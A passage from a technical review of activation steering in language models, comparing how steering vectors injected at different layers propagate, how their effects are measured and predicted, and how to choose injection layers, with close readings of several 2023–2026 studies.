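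But this test compares vectors within a layer, while the claim is about differences between layers. The test also doesn't explain why steering at layer 5 works fairly well, even though the resulting shift is nearly orthogonal to the layer-14 vector when it reaches layer 14. One possible explanation is that the shift varies from token to token (its consistency at layer 14 is 0.53), so it may have effects that the orthogonal vectors, which were the same at every token, can't. Another is that the shift contains enough of the layer-14 vector to steer the model despite the low cosine.

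There is also some evidence that a vector can take effect in layers after the one where it is added. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studied how Gemma-2-9B handles conflicts between sources of knowledge and found an important sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 28. The most similar features in other layers resembled it less, and steered less strongly, the farther they were from layer 28. But adding the layer-28 vector itself at earlier layers had an effect comparable to adding it at layer 28. A simple explanation is that the residual stream carries the vector to the layers that use it. If so, steering at different layers can rely on the same mechanism.

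A more direct test would be to take the mean shift that a layer-5 vector causes at layer 14, add it at layer 14 of an otherwise unsteered run, and measure the accuracy. If this recovered most of the accuracy gain, a fixed vector at layer 14 would be enough to reproduce the effect of steering at layer 5. Copying the full shift at every token wouldn't test this, because everything after layer 14 in that forward pass depends only on layer 14's output, so the copy would reproduce the steered result regardless of the mechanism.

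### Accumulated and local change

Asking for a flattering answer in the prompt also changes the activations at every layer, and this change is a useful comparison for a steering vector meant to have the same effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measures it by generating an answer with the instruction in the prompt, then feeding the same answer to the model with and without the instruction. The paper distinguishes two versions of this measurement.

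The accumulated change at a layer is the activation with the instruction minus the activation without it, so it includes everything the instruction has caused up to that layer. The local change is only what the instruction adds at that layer. Measuring it requires running the layer a second time on the prompted activations from the previous layer, but with the activations at the instruction's own tokens replaced by ones from an unsteered run. The local change is the layer's ordinary prompted activations minus the output of this second run.

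An induced shift accumulates across layers, so subtracting the shift at the previous layer gives the change in one layer's own output, as in the third row of the toy table. This increment includes the layer's response to changes from earlier layers, so it is not quite what Heyman and Vandeputte mean by local change. When a vector is injected at one layer, all later increments are responses to that injection. An instruction can also supply new input at every layer, because attention heads can read its tokens again each time.

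Mistaking the accumulated change at a layer for that layer's own contribution leads to steering too strongly. Suppose an instruction contributes one unit in the same direction at each of three layers, and nothing reacts to it. The accumulated changes are 1, 2 and 3. If an experimenter adds these totals as steering vectors, each at its own layer, the accumulated changes become 1, 3 and 6. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) warns of this compounding for vectors built from the average prompted-minus-unprompted difference at each layer. Adding 1 at each layer would reproduce the original totals.

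The natural change is also uneven across tokens. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic shifted the activations strongly at some tokens of the answer and hardly at all at others. A standard steering vector shifts every token equally at the injection layer, so Heyman and Vandeputte trained replacement models that estimate from each activation how far to push it. For single-layer steering in Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the average score on three personality traits from 57.4 to 66.8, compared with 91.5 for prompting at the same level of coherence. Steering at every layer scored 95.8 even with the same push at every token, so unevenness at the injection layer can't fully explain why single-layer steering falls short.

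To compare footprints directly, they divided the length of the difference between the two shifts by the length of the prompt's shift:

relative error = |prompt shift − steering shift| / |prompt shift|

The relative error is 0 when the steered activations match the prompted ones exactly, and 1 when there is no steering. Steering Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy at one layer raised the error above 1 at that layer, so the steered activations there were farther from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations had been. The error then fell below 1 in later layers.

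A value above 1 is hard to interpret because it can come from a wrong direction or an excessive dose. If the prompt's shift is (1, 0), a steering shift of (0, 1) gives an error of 1.41 and one of (3, 0) gives 2. Values below 1 are more informative. Squaring the formula shows that the error at a token can be below 1 only if the two shifts have a positive dot product larger than half the squared length of the steering shift. The steering shift at the later layers must therefore point partly in the same direction as the natural change.

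Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly returns to its default behaviour in later layers. For some of their vectors, a simpler reason is that they trained the vectors to match the prompted activations at the injection layer and all later layers. They also measured how much footprints vary between equivalent instructions with different wording. From layer 10 onwards, this variation was larger than the error of their best all-layer replacement model. A footprint study should include such a comparison, because we can hardly expect a steering vector to match one wording's footprint more closely than another wording does.

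### Predicting the shift with a linear map

For a small enough dose, one can predict the induced shift without running the steered model. The layer-to-layer Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the activation at layer m with respect to the activation at layer i, computed on an unsteered run. It gives the prediction

Δ(m) ≈ J αs

At a single token, J is the product of one matrix per layer. Each of these is the identity matrix I, which comes from the residual connection, plus a matrix L that describes how the layer's own output responds. For two layers,

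(I + L₂)(I + L₁)s = s + L₁s + L₂s + L₂L₁s

The prediction includes terms for the vector itself, each layer's response to it, and the second layer's response to what the first layer added. When the vector is added at several tokens, the prediction also needs terms for what attention carries between those tokens.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses this approximation to plan small corrections at every layer, steering only the final token. They report that a given layer's Jacobians are highly correlated across different inputs, so one set of matrices, computed around an average activation, could serve for many prompts. Some of this similarity is automatic because each of these Jacobians contains the same identity matrix. The approach may suit larger models better. According to *As Language Models Scale,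 Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026), small linear models more accurately describe how nearby activations change through the layers when the language model is larger.

One can also learn a linear map from examples instead of computing derivatives. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fits a matrix and a constant to predict how a steering vector will change a set of sparse-autoencoder features. The method then uses the fit to design vectors with fewer side effects.

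Linear prediction gets worse as the dose increases. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives similar formulas for a vector passing through normalisation and an MLP, and notes that the terms they leave out grow with the square of the perturbation's length. Doubling a small dose therefore roughly quadruples the error, and roughly doubles the error as a fraction of the predicted shift.

Normalisation alone makes a linear prediction inaccurate at large doses. For a vector added at right angles to the original content, the linear prediction keeps the original content at full strength and scales the added vector in proportion to the dose. This is almost right at a relative dose of 10%, where the original content keeps 99.5% of its strength after normalisation. At 100%, both parts have only 71% of their predicted strength.

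The thresholds that Janiak and colleagues found are a more serious obstacle. Inside a stable region, the Jacobian predicts almost no effect at any dose, so it misses the jump at the threshold. A quick check is to repeat the steered run twice, once at half the dose and once with the sign reversed. If the response is linear, the shift halves in the first run and exactly reverses in the second.

### Searching for the largest shifts

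The experiments so far measure how much a given vector changes the activations at later layers. One can also search for vectors of a given length that change a later layer's activations the most. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced a method for this, known as MELBO. It trains a vector at an early layer to maximise the change at a later one, without any description of the behaviour the vector should produce. A vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt made Qwen-1.8B-Base reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

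The vector had to be of intermediate length, since short vectors did little and long ones risked producing gibberish. Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the normal answer, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner argue that directions with an unusually large effect on later activations must be ones that the later layers use.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) introduces Power Steering, which solves the linear version of the same problem. The vectors that produce the largest predicted shift for their length are the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian, J. Power Steering finds them without computing the whole matrix by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by J and then by its transpose, rescaling it each time. Each round increases the strongest direction's share of the trial vector. Finding a handful of vectors for one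 pair of layers takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes, so it is practical to cover every pair in a model.

Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about AI risk. Power Steering closely matched MELBO on preferences measured at the first generated token, and MELBO did slightly better on sampled answers. Both steered more strongly than vectors built from contrasting pairs of prompts. At these doses, the linear approximation seems to find most of the directions that matter for the first token. Its singular vectors have no preferred sign, because reversing one reverses the predicted shift without changing its length. The behaviour may change for only one sign, so an experimenter needs to test both.

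Neither search guarantees a change in behaviour. Mack and Turner trained 32 mutually orthogonal vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a prompt that asked how to make a bomb. They optimised each vector to change later activations as much as possible, but most only changed the wording of the model's refusal.

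## Comparing behaviour across injection and reading layers

A steering vector can change later activations a lot but barely change the answer, so a footprint should also include a record of the output. Researchers plot this record in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both put the layer number on the horizontal axis.

An injection-layer curve shows how the model's final output depends on which layer receives the injection. Each point is a separate intervention, usually with its own vector. For a reading-layer curve, the experimenter keeps the injection fixed and converts the residual stream at each later layer into a provisional output, usually with the logit lens. All the points on this curve come from the same forward pass, and only the last is an output the model produces.

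The injection-layer and reading-layer curves can slope in opposite directions. Suppose attention heads at layer 20 turn a steering vector into a refusal. If the experimenter adds the vector at layer 5, the provisional output hardly changes until layer 20 and then moves sharply towards refusal, so the reading-layer curve rises. The injection-layer curve falls after layer 20 because a vector added later does not pass through those heads. A rising reading-layer curve is therefore not evidence that injecting later would work better.

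### Scoring the output

For a question with two possible answers, the simplest score is the logit difference: the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) measures steering by how much the vector changes this difference. The score needs only one forward pass and detects effects too small to change the answer. But it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Moving from −1 to +1 raises the target's share of the two answers from 27% to 73%, which means little if the two answers together have a probability of 1%. The score also can't separate the behaviour from a general preference for "yes", the problem that Hahami and colleagues exposed.

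Some studies, including *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), report the share itself. Shares are easier to read than logits, but they saturate. A gain of 2 logits raises a share from 50% to 88%, but from 98% to only 99.7%. The height of a curve therefore depends partly on how close the share was to 50% before steering.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the whole next-token distribution without steering, p₀, with the steered one, p_α:

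KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p_α(y)]

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, so the divergence changes with any shift in probability but doesn't show which tokens became more likely. If steering moves half of the probability to a token that had almost none, the divergence is about 0.69, whether that token is "Sorry" or gibberish.

Judging generated answers comes closest to measuring what users would notice. The model writes full answers, and another language model scores them, typically for how strongly they show the behaviour and how coherent they are. This catches incoherent text and answers in which the model recovers from the steering. However, it is slow, the scores depend on the judge, and an early change of wording can alter everything after it. Raj chose layers using two-choice questions and found that the effects transferred unevenly to free text. A reasonable compromise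 is to scan all layers with the logit difference and then judge generations at a few of them.

### A reading-layer curve in GPT-2 Small

In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) covered both curves with a grid. They paired injection layers with later reading layers, which allows up to 66 combinations in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, and varied the steering strength α. In their main example, the prompt describes a worry, offers a supportive reply (A) and an unsupportive one (B), and ends with "I choose (". They measured the logit of A minus the logit of B.

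When the researchers injected the vector at layer 0, the logit difference rose steeply with α when read at layer 1, but the slope was shallow by layer 11. They suggest that the model encodes reassurance early and that later layers dilute it.

Layer 11 is the last layer, so the reading there is the model's output, and the vector's effect on it was weak. The steep slope at layer 1 is harder to interpret because Ismail and colleagues added the vector at layer 0, so a strong reading one layer later doesn't show that the model encodes reassurance there by itself.

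The growth of the residual stream would also produce some of the decline. Let u be the unembedding vector for A minus the one for B. If the logit lens includes the final normalisation, then for small doses the slope at reading layer m is roughly proportional to

u · Δ(m) / (α |h(m)|)

where Δ(m) is the induced shift and |h(m)| the length of the unsteered stream. If no later layer responds to the vector, Δ(m) stays at αs and the slope falls as the stream gets longer. A stream five times as long at layer 11 as at layer 1 would cut the slope to a fifth. "Dilution" is a fair word for this, since the vector makes up a smaller part of what reaches the output, but it doesn't require later layers to do anything to reassurance in particular. Multiplying each slope by |h(m)| would show how much of the decline remains to be explained.

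The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, because it assumes they represent tokens the same way the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens has a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens reduces this bias by learning a correction for each layer before it applies the unembedding. In the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible* (2026), the top token from the logit lens was correct 3.9% of the time at layer 1, compared with 9.7% for the tuned lens. At layer 11, both scored 39.0%. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also warns against trusting the logit lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers.

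A lens that simply missed most of the effect would have made the layer-1 slope too shallow, but Ismail and colleagues found a steep slope. But an inaccurate lens could also overestimate the effect and make the slope too steep. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens would help, although tuned lenses are trained on unsteered activations and may be inaccurate on steered ones.

The answer letters are a bigger worry. In the format Ismail and colleagues describe, the supportive reply is always (A). Their vector is the mean activation at the end of prompts that choose (A) minus the mean for prompts that choose (B), so it contains the difference between the letters as well as the difference in attitude. The output measure compares the same two letters. This overlap alone could produce a steep slope just after layer 0.

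Their controls don't rule it out. With injection at layer 3 and reading at layer 6, a random vector and an orthogonal one gave flat lines, but neither was built from the two letters. The random vector also has length one, while the steering vector as defined keeps its natural length, so the injections may differ in strength. Swapping the letters in half of the prompts would remove the problem.

In their dose sweep, Ismail and colleagues describe a tipping point near α = 0, where the preference flips from B to A. Any smooth curve would flip there if the unsteered model is almost indifferent between the two answers, so the flip isn't evidence of a threshold like those Janiak and colleagues found. Ismail and colleagues also take the low KL divergence at layer 11 as a sign that the model remained fluent, but it is equally a sign that the vector had little effect.

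### One trained vector per layer

The most informative injection-layer curve comes from Sinii and colleagues, who trained a separate vector for each layer to improve mathematical reasoning. Training adjusts both the direction and the length of each vector, so a poor choice of either is less likely to explain a weak result at a given layer. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities in the sampled runs and always picks the most probable token in the greedy runs. The share of the gain is calculated from the sampled scores.

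| Vector added at | Accuracy, sampled | Share of full fine-tuning's gain | Accuracy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 14.3% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Layers 0 to 22 | 35.1% to 40.1% | 71% to 87% | 36.5% to 43.9% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% | 22% | 31.4% |
| Layer 24 | 21.1% | 23% | 33.4% |
| Layer 25 | 38.2% | 81% | 40.8% |
| Layer 26 | 36.9% | 77% | 39.6% |
| Layer 27 (last) | 29.4% | 51% | 38.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, no vector | 43.8% | 100% | 46.0% |

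A vector at any of the first 23 layers recovers most of the gain. The curve for Llama3.1-8B-It is similar, with layers 0 to 29 recovering 63% to 88% of the gain and the last layer, 31, only 20%. Curves this flat are weak evidence of where the models reason, because the residual stream can carry an early vector to whichever layers use it, and a later vector can reach the same layers directly or produce the same output in another way.

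The shape also depends on how the model generates text. Qwen's last layer looks much worse than its middle layers with sampling, but comes within a point of layer 21 with greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector can't concentrate the model's probabilities enough on its own, and that greedy decoding removes the need to.

Sinii and colleagues investigated the dip at layers 23 and 24 by training further vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance largely recovered once they placed the vector after the normalisation at the input of layer 25. They conclude that this normalisation limits what the vector can do, so the dip does not necessarily mean that layers 23 and 24 have little to do with reasoning.

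How it does so is unclear. Vectors added at layers 0 to 22 work well even though their effects pass through the same normalisation. Perhaps the layers in between convert those effects into changes that survive it, and a vector added at layer 23 or 24 has too few layers left for that. Whatever the mechanism, the dip comes from something that happens after the injection, so it is weak evidence about what layers 23 and 24 represent.

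### Predicting a good layer

Raj notes that the effect of a difference-in-means vector can vary sharply with layer and strength. The experiments steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj first added and subtracted each vector at every layer, then tried several values of the strength α at the nine layers around the best one.

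Raj used the same values of α at every layer, so the relative dose could differ between layers, as in Hahami and colleagues' experiment. Raj reports the relative dose for the chosen settings, which makes such differences visible, but selects the layers by their effect at the tested values of α.

A full sweep over layers and doses takes a lot of work when every point needs judged text, so several groups have looked for scores that identify good layers in advance. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt-boundary alignment. Five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions give 500 activation differences at the last prompt token. The alignment at a layer is the average cosine over all pairs of these differences, so it is high when the differences point in similar directions across prompts and questions.

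Layers with high alignment tended to steer well at a suitable dose, though which layers these were varied a lot between behaviours. Robertson and colleagues then limited an automated search to the 15 best-aligned layers. On average, this reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2 and hardly changed the final result. However, the final result was noticeably worse in 8 of 60 combinations of model and behaviour, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale. These failures mostly occurred where activations at the end of the prompt and activations averaged over the answer gave unrelated alignment profiles. This makes sense because alignment was computed from the prompt and the steering vectors from the answers.

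*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, a measure of how far apart two groups lie relative to their spread. For vectors averaged over whole texts, the top-ranked layer gave a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement in open-ended answers, and the best of the top three gave 100%. Testing one layer took 5 steered runs and testing three took 15, compared with 110 for the full sweep. For vectors built from prompts alone, the top-ranked layer gave only 80%, and it was sometimes far from the best.

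LayerNavigator, another method, scores each layer by adding a measure of how well it separates positive from negative examples to a measure of how consistently individual pairs of examples agree with the overall direction. Le and Le tested its stability by rewriting the example prompts with synonyms, altered characters or substituted words. They searched for the edits that weakened steering most while keeping the meaning similar, so this is a harsher test than ordinary typing errors. They then rebuilt the vectors and reran LayerNavigator. They report that the top-ranked layer moved by up to 17 positions, but their detailed results include average shifts of 20 for one way of building vectors in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

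The selected layer can end up far from the best one because the best layer has moved, rather than because the scores are wrong. For difference-in-means vectors in Qwen3-14B, the selected layer moved by an average of only 0.7 to 5 positions across three behaviours, but its distance from the layer that worked best rose from 1 or 2 positions to between 9 and 17. The best layer must therefore have moved by at least 7 positions.

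Such a jump may matter less than it seems, because if many layers work about equally well, small changes decide which one comes first. In the Qwen model that Sinii and colleagues studied, layers 14 and 16 scored 40.0% and 40.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Reporting every layer within the margin of error is more useful than reporting a single best layer. The best layer may also differ between inputs, which an average over prompts hides. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose the layer for each prompt.

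### Choosing a layer by probe accuracy

Another common guide is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour from activations at one layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used probes at every fourth layer of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Given 100 mildly awkward requests, the model answered 58 and replied to the other 42 with a clarifying question. The probes predicted which it would do from the last token before the reply. Their accuracy was 63% at layer 0 and 74% at layer 20, then stayed between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76. Chance was 50%.

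Layer 40 is the middle of the network, but it is close to the start of this plateau, not in the middle as the paper says. The plateau's middle would be layer 56. A plateau is also expected in a residual stream, because information that one layer writes usually remains readable in later ones. The rise before layer 36 is therefore more informative than the plateau, though it shows only where the information becomes easy to read. Some of that information concerns the prompt and not the model's decision. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had not written any of the replies, reached 72%, probably because some requests are more ambiguous than others.

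In the steering experiment, adding the difference-in-means vector from layer 40 at that layer raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86% at the highest dose, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. At that highest dose, the vector was 99% as long as a typical activation. The additive runs had no random-vector control of equal length, but general disruption is unlikely to explain why adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects. So intervening on this direction at layer 40 can control the behaviour. Without injections at other layers, the experiment can't show whether layer 40 works better than layer 20 or 60.

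A further test removed the component along this direction from the residual stream. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 on the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the unsteered model's behaviour. But the component was removed at all 80 layers, so the test does not isolate the effect of layer 40.

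The layer where a probe detects a concept best can be the wrong layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering across layers in three models that process text, audio and images. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes detected emotion best at the last layer (layer 27, counting from 0). Adding a joy vector there raised a separate classifier's probability for joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector.

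The reported effect of steering outside the probe's best layer is 0.55, about 26 times the effect of steering at that layer. But that figure comes from injecting at four layers at once (10, 14, 18 and 22), so it combines a change of depth with three extra injections. Injecting at layer 18 alone gave 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.31. The result at layer 27 does show that high probe accuracy can coincide with no measurable steering effect, but the size of the gap between single layers remains uncertain, especially with only 30 prompts.

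*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate measures to choose layers for detection and for steering, so it does not assume that the same layers are best for both. It steers a block of five adjacent layers because the causal effect was spread across neighbouring layers.

### What a peak can mean

A peak in an injection-layer curve has several possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

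| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The activations at that layer give a better steering vector | Inject the same vector at every layer, or train one for each layer, and see whether the peak flattens |
| Enough layers remain to process the vector | Keep the vector and relative dose fixed, and see whether the effect falls as the injection moves towards the output |
| The dose suits that layer | Try several relative doses at every layer and compare the best results |
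| The unsteered model represents the behaviour there | Copy in that layer's activation from a prompt that naturally produces the behaviour |

The first two explanations are enough to explain a peak in the middle of a network. Suppose the quality of the vector rises in proportion to relative depth d, because later activations represent the behaviour more clearly, while the processing that remains falls as 1 − d. If the steering effect is the product of the two, d(1 − d), it peaks exactly halfway through, even though nothing special happens at that layer. Wang and colleagues propose a similar two-factor account of their results, in which steering works best where the concept is already readable and later layers can still respond to it.

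## Separating direct output effects from processing in the final layers

A vector injected in the middle of a network can reach the output by thousands of routes, but one injected near the end has few enough to list. A vector added to the last layer's output passes through only the final normalisation and the unembedding, so it changes only the logits. It doesn't enter the KV cache, because the last layer has already computed its keys and values. A vector injected one layer earlier also passes through the last layer's attention sublayer and MLP. Sinii and colleagues examined both cases using the mathematics vectors from their layer sweep. Comparing the two cases separates the vector's direct effect on the output from the effect of processing in the last layer.

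### A constant push on the logits

Leave out the final normalisation for a moment, and let u(t) be the unembedding vector of token t. Injecting αs at the last layer changes the logit of t by

α u(t) · s

This number is the same at every position of every text, but the change in probability varies because softmax turns the difference between two logits into odds. Suppose only two tokens matter, "To" and "We", and the vector raises the logit of "To" by 3 relative to "We". This multiplies the odds of "To" by e³, or about 20, at every position. At the start of an answer, where the odds might be 1 to 3, its probability rises from 25% to 87%. Halfway through a sentence, where the odds might be 1 to 10,000, it rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. The effect differs between these positions only because the unsteered model's odds differ, though it can look as if the vector's contribution depends on context.

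Normalisation complicates this slightly, because the vector has less effect on the logits at positions where the residual stream has a large norm, and adding a large vector shrinks the rest of the stream's contribution to the logits.

No later layers can change a steering vector added at the last layer, so the usual objection to the logit lens doesn't apply there. Sinii and colleagues multiplied Qwen's last-layer vector by the unembedding matrix, leaving out the normalisation. "To" scored highest, at 42.5, with a cosine of 0.37. No other token had a cosine above 0.16, and half of the top ten were variants of "to". Adding the vector would not raise the logit for "To" by 42.5, because the model divides the residual stream by its length before unembedding.

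The match was much weaker for Llama3.1-8B-It, where the top tokens were "final", with a cosine of 0.12, and "Step", with 0.11. Llama has about 128,000 tokens, so even a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the closest one, assuming the token vectors point in unrelated directions.

To find out where the vectors take effect, Sinii and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without steering on 256 problems from DeepScaleR, their training dataset. In Qwen, the probability of "To", with and without a leading space, increased the most, mostly at the first generated token. In Llama, the effect was strongest for "Step" at the first token, even though "final" has the higher logit-lens score. The odds probably explain this too, since "Step" is a plausible first word for a solution and "final" rarely is.

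### Supplying the word instead of the vector

If the vector works mainly by changing the first word, then supplying that word without steering should work almost as well. Sinii and colleagues tested this by adding "To" or "Step" to the end of each prompt and having the unsteered model continue. The table gives average accuracy on their six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the others.

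| Model and decoding | Unsteered | First word supplied | Last-layer vector | Share of the vector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, greedy | 24.8% | 35.5% | 38.7% | 77% |
| Qwen, sampled | 14.3% | 25.5% | 29.4% | 74% |
| Llama, greedy | 21.5% | 22.4% | 21.6% | The vector gains only 0.1 points |
| Llama, sampled | 11.7% | 13.4% | 14.7% | 57% |

In Qwen, the word "To" alone gains 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens, which shows which tokens the vector promotes but not whether promoting them improves the answers. The remaining quarter may come from later positions where "To" is also plausible, such as the start of a new paragraph. Applying the vector everywhere except at the first token would test this.

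The Llama result is much less clear. With sampling, the word gains 1.7 points and the vector gains 3.0. The vector's score varies by about half a point between runs, so the word's 57% share of the vector's gain is very rough. With greedy decoding, the word does slightly better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later steps because it can't be switched off after the first token, but the differences are under a point and may not be real.

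The experiment doesn't show why "To" helps. Beginning an answer with "To find the area" probably leads the model to describe a method before it gives a result. Part of the gain could also come from formatting. In the same paper, the unsteered Llama model scored 3.3% with one prompt template and 11.8% with another, a difference almost three times the gain from its last-layer vector. Whatever the reason, the last-layer vector only changes a word, and the ordinary layers then do the mathematics from the changed text.

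### Three routes through the last block

Qwen's penultimate-layer vector reaches 36.9% with sampling, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector, so it seems to benefit from passing through the last block. The residual stream is x as it enters that block, y after attention adds its output, and z after the MLP adds its own. A vector added to x can affect z by staying in the stream unchanged, by altering attention's output, and by altering the MLP's output. Sinii and colleagues added the same vector at different points to include or exclude these effects. For each version, they had the model write full solutions and measured its accuracy.

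| Run | Where the vector enters | Routes available |
|---|---|---|
| Full steering | x | Attention, MLP and direct |
| Skip-Attn | y | MLP and direct |
| Skip-Layer | z | Direct only |
| Single projection | y, plus the query, key or value input of one head | MLP, direct and one path through one head |
| Steer-Head | y, plus all three inputs of one head | MLP, direct and one whole head |
| Skip-Head | x, except that one head gets the unsteered stream | Everything but that head |

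The runs that steer one projection or one head evidently also keep the vector at y, because most of them score about the same as Skip-Attn instead of falling to the unsteered level.

The gap between the unsteered model and Skip-Layer measures the vector's direct effect on the output. Moving the vector from z to y adds the MLP's response to it, so the gap between Skip-Layer and Skip-Attn measures that response. The gap between Skip-Attn and full steering covers everything that starts in attention, including the MLP's response to whatever attention adds. Because the MLP is nonlinear, these gaps aren't necessarily fixed shares of the effect and could differ if the routes were added in another order.

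### The result in Qwen

Skip-Layer scored lower than full steering but still helped, so part of the vector's effect on the output is direct. Skip-Attn kept more than half of the gain, which Sinii and colleagues take to mean that the MLP is the main contributor within the block. But Skip-Attn also includes the direct effect, so its share of the gain isn't enough to show this. The last-layer vector, which has only the direct route, achieves 67% of the penultimate vector's gain over the unsteered model. The evidence for the MLP is therefore how much Skip-Attn outperforms Skip-Layer.

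Inserting the vector into any single query or key projection, or into any of three of the four value projections, made little difference. Inserting it into the remaining value projection closed the whole gap between Skip-Attn and full steering. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vector leaves the attention pattern largely unchanged and acts through the OV path.

This value projection serves more than one head. Most open models now use grouped-query attention, in which a group of query heads shares one set of key and value projections (*PeekKV*, 2026). Qwen-2.5-7B, which has the same layout, has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer (*What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, 2026), so each value projection feeds seven heads. The experiment therefore narrows the attention route to a quarter of the layer's value computation. This projection was also the best of 36 single-projection insertions,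 and selecting the best of that many tends to overstate its effect slightly.

When Sinii and colleagues added the vector after attention, it raised the probability of "To" at the start of paragraphs, of "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", and of line breaks and Python comment markers. They suggest that avoiding "solution" may discourage the model from finishing too early. In an earlier study of four base models, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors across the layers and found with the logit lens that these similarly favoured logical connectors and tokens from structured languages.

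The last two layers' vectors both promote "To", although the mean shifts they produce at the last layer point in quite different directions. Using both vectors together is no better than using the penultimate vector alone. In a separate set of runs, the pair scored 36.4%, the penultimate vector alone 37.5%, and the last-layer vector alone 30.6%. The penultimate vector may already provide most of what the last-layer vector would add, or the combined strength of the two may be too large. Training them together would help distinguish these explanations.

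### Why the attention weights drop out

A simple calculation explains how a vector can pass through attention without depending on where attention looks. At one position, a head computes the weighted average of the values v(j), with weights a(j) that sum to one. If steering adds the same vector s to the value input at every position, each value grows by the same amount, c = W_V s, where W_V is the value matrix. The average becomes

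Σ a(j) (v(j) + c) = Σ a(j) v(j) + c

For example, if two positions have values 4 and 10, adding c = 2 to both raises their weighted average by 2. The average rises from 5.8 to 7.8 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and from 8.8 to 10.8 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

Multiplying by the output matrix W_O then adds W_O W_V s to the residual stream, again at every position. When seven heads share a value projection, W_O stands for the sum of their seven output matrices. The input to the second half of the block is now

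y + s + W_O W_V s

Attention transforms the steering vector once, in the same way for every token, and adds the result to the original vector. Computing this sum in advance and adding it after attention would have exactly the same effect.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved the same result for the constants that many models add to their values. They also proved that a constant added to every key has no effect at all. If every key grows by d, the score for position j becomes

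q · (k(j) + d) = q · k(j) + q · d

The extra term is the same for every j, and adding the same constant to all of softmax's inputs does not change its output. A constant added to the queries does not cancel, because its product with the key varies with j.

Namazifar and colleagues checked this by replacing the constants in RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on a two-answer sentiment test stayed at 96.4% when they replaced the key constants, but fell to 70.1% when they replaced the query constants and to 49.1%, about chance, when they replaced the value constants.

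In the single-projection runs, inserting the steering vector only into the keys should therefore do almost nothing, whatever the vector is, so the weak result there isn't evidence that this particular vector avoids the QK path. The cancellation is not quite exact in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position. A constant in the keys can then favour some distances over others, but its effect still can't depend on what the attended token contains. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists rotary encoding among the features of Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller related model.

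The query runs are more informative, because adding a constant to a query can change which tokens the head attends to. But they steer one head at a time, so they would miss a small change spread over all 28 heads. Steering every query at once while leaving the values alone would be a better test. Sinii and colleagues infer from accuracy that the attention pattern is unchanged, so comparing attention weights between steered and unsteered runs on the same text would be better still.

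### When the contribution is not constant

The calculation assumes that the vector is added at every position. If an experimenter steers only the generated tokens, the contribution depends on the attention weights. The added term is then c multiplied by the total attention weight on those tokens, so a head that places half of its attention on them adds half of c.

It also ignores the normalisation before attention. Full steering adds the vector to the residual stream before this normalisation, so the vector's relative size depends on the norm of the stream at each position. The value vectors therefore change by different amounts at different positions, and the effect on the head's output depends on which positions it attends to.

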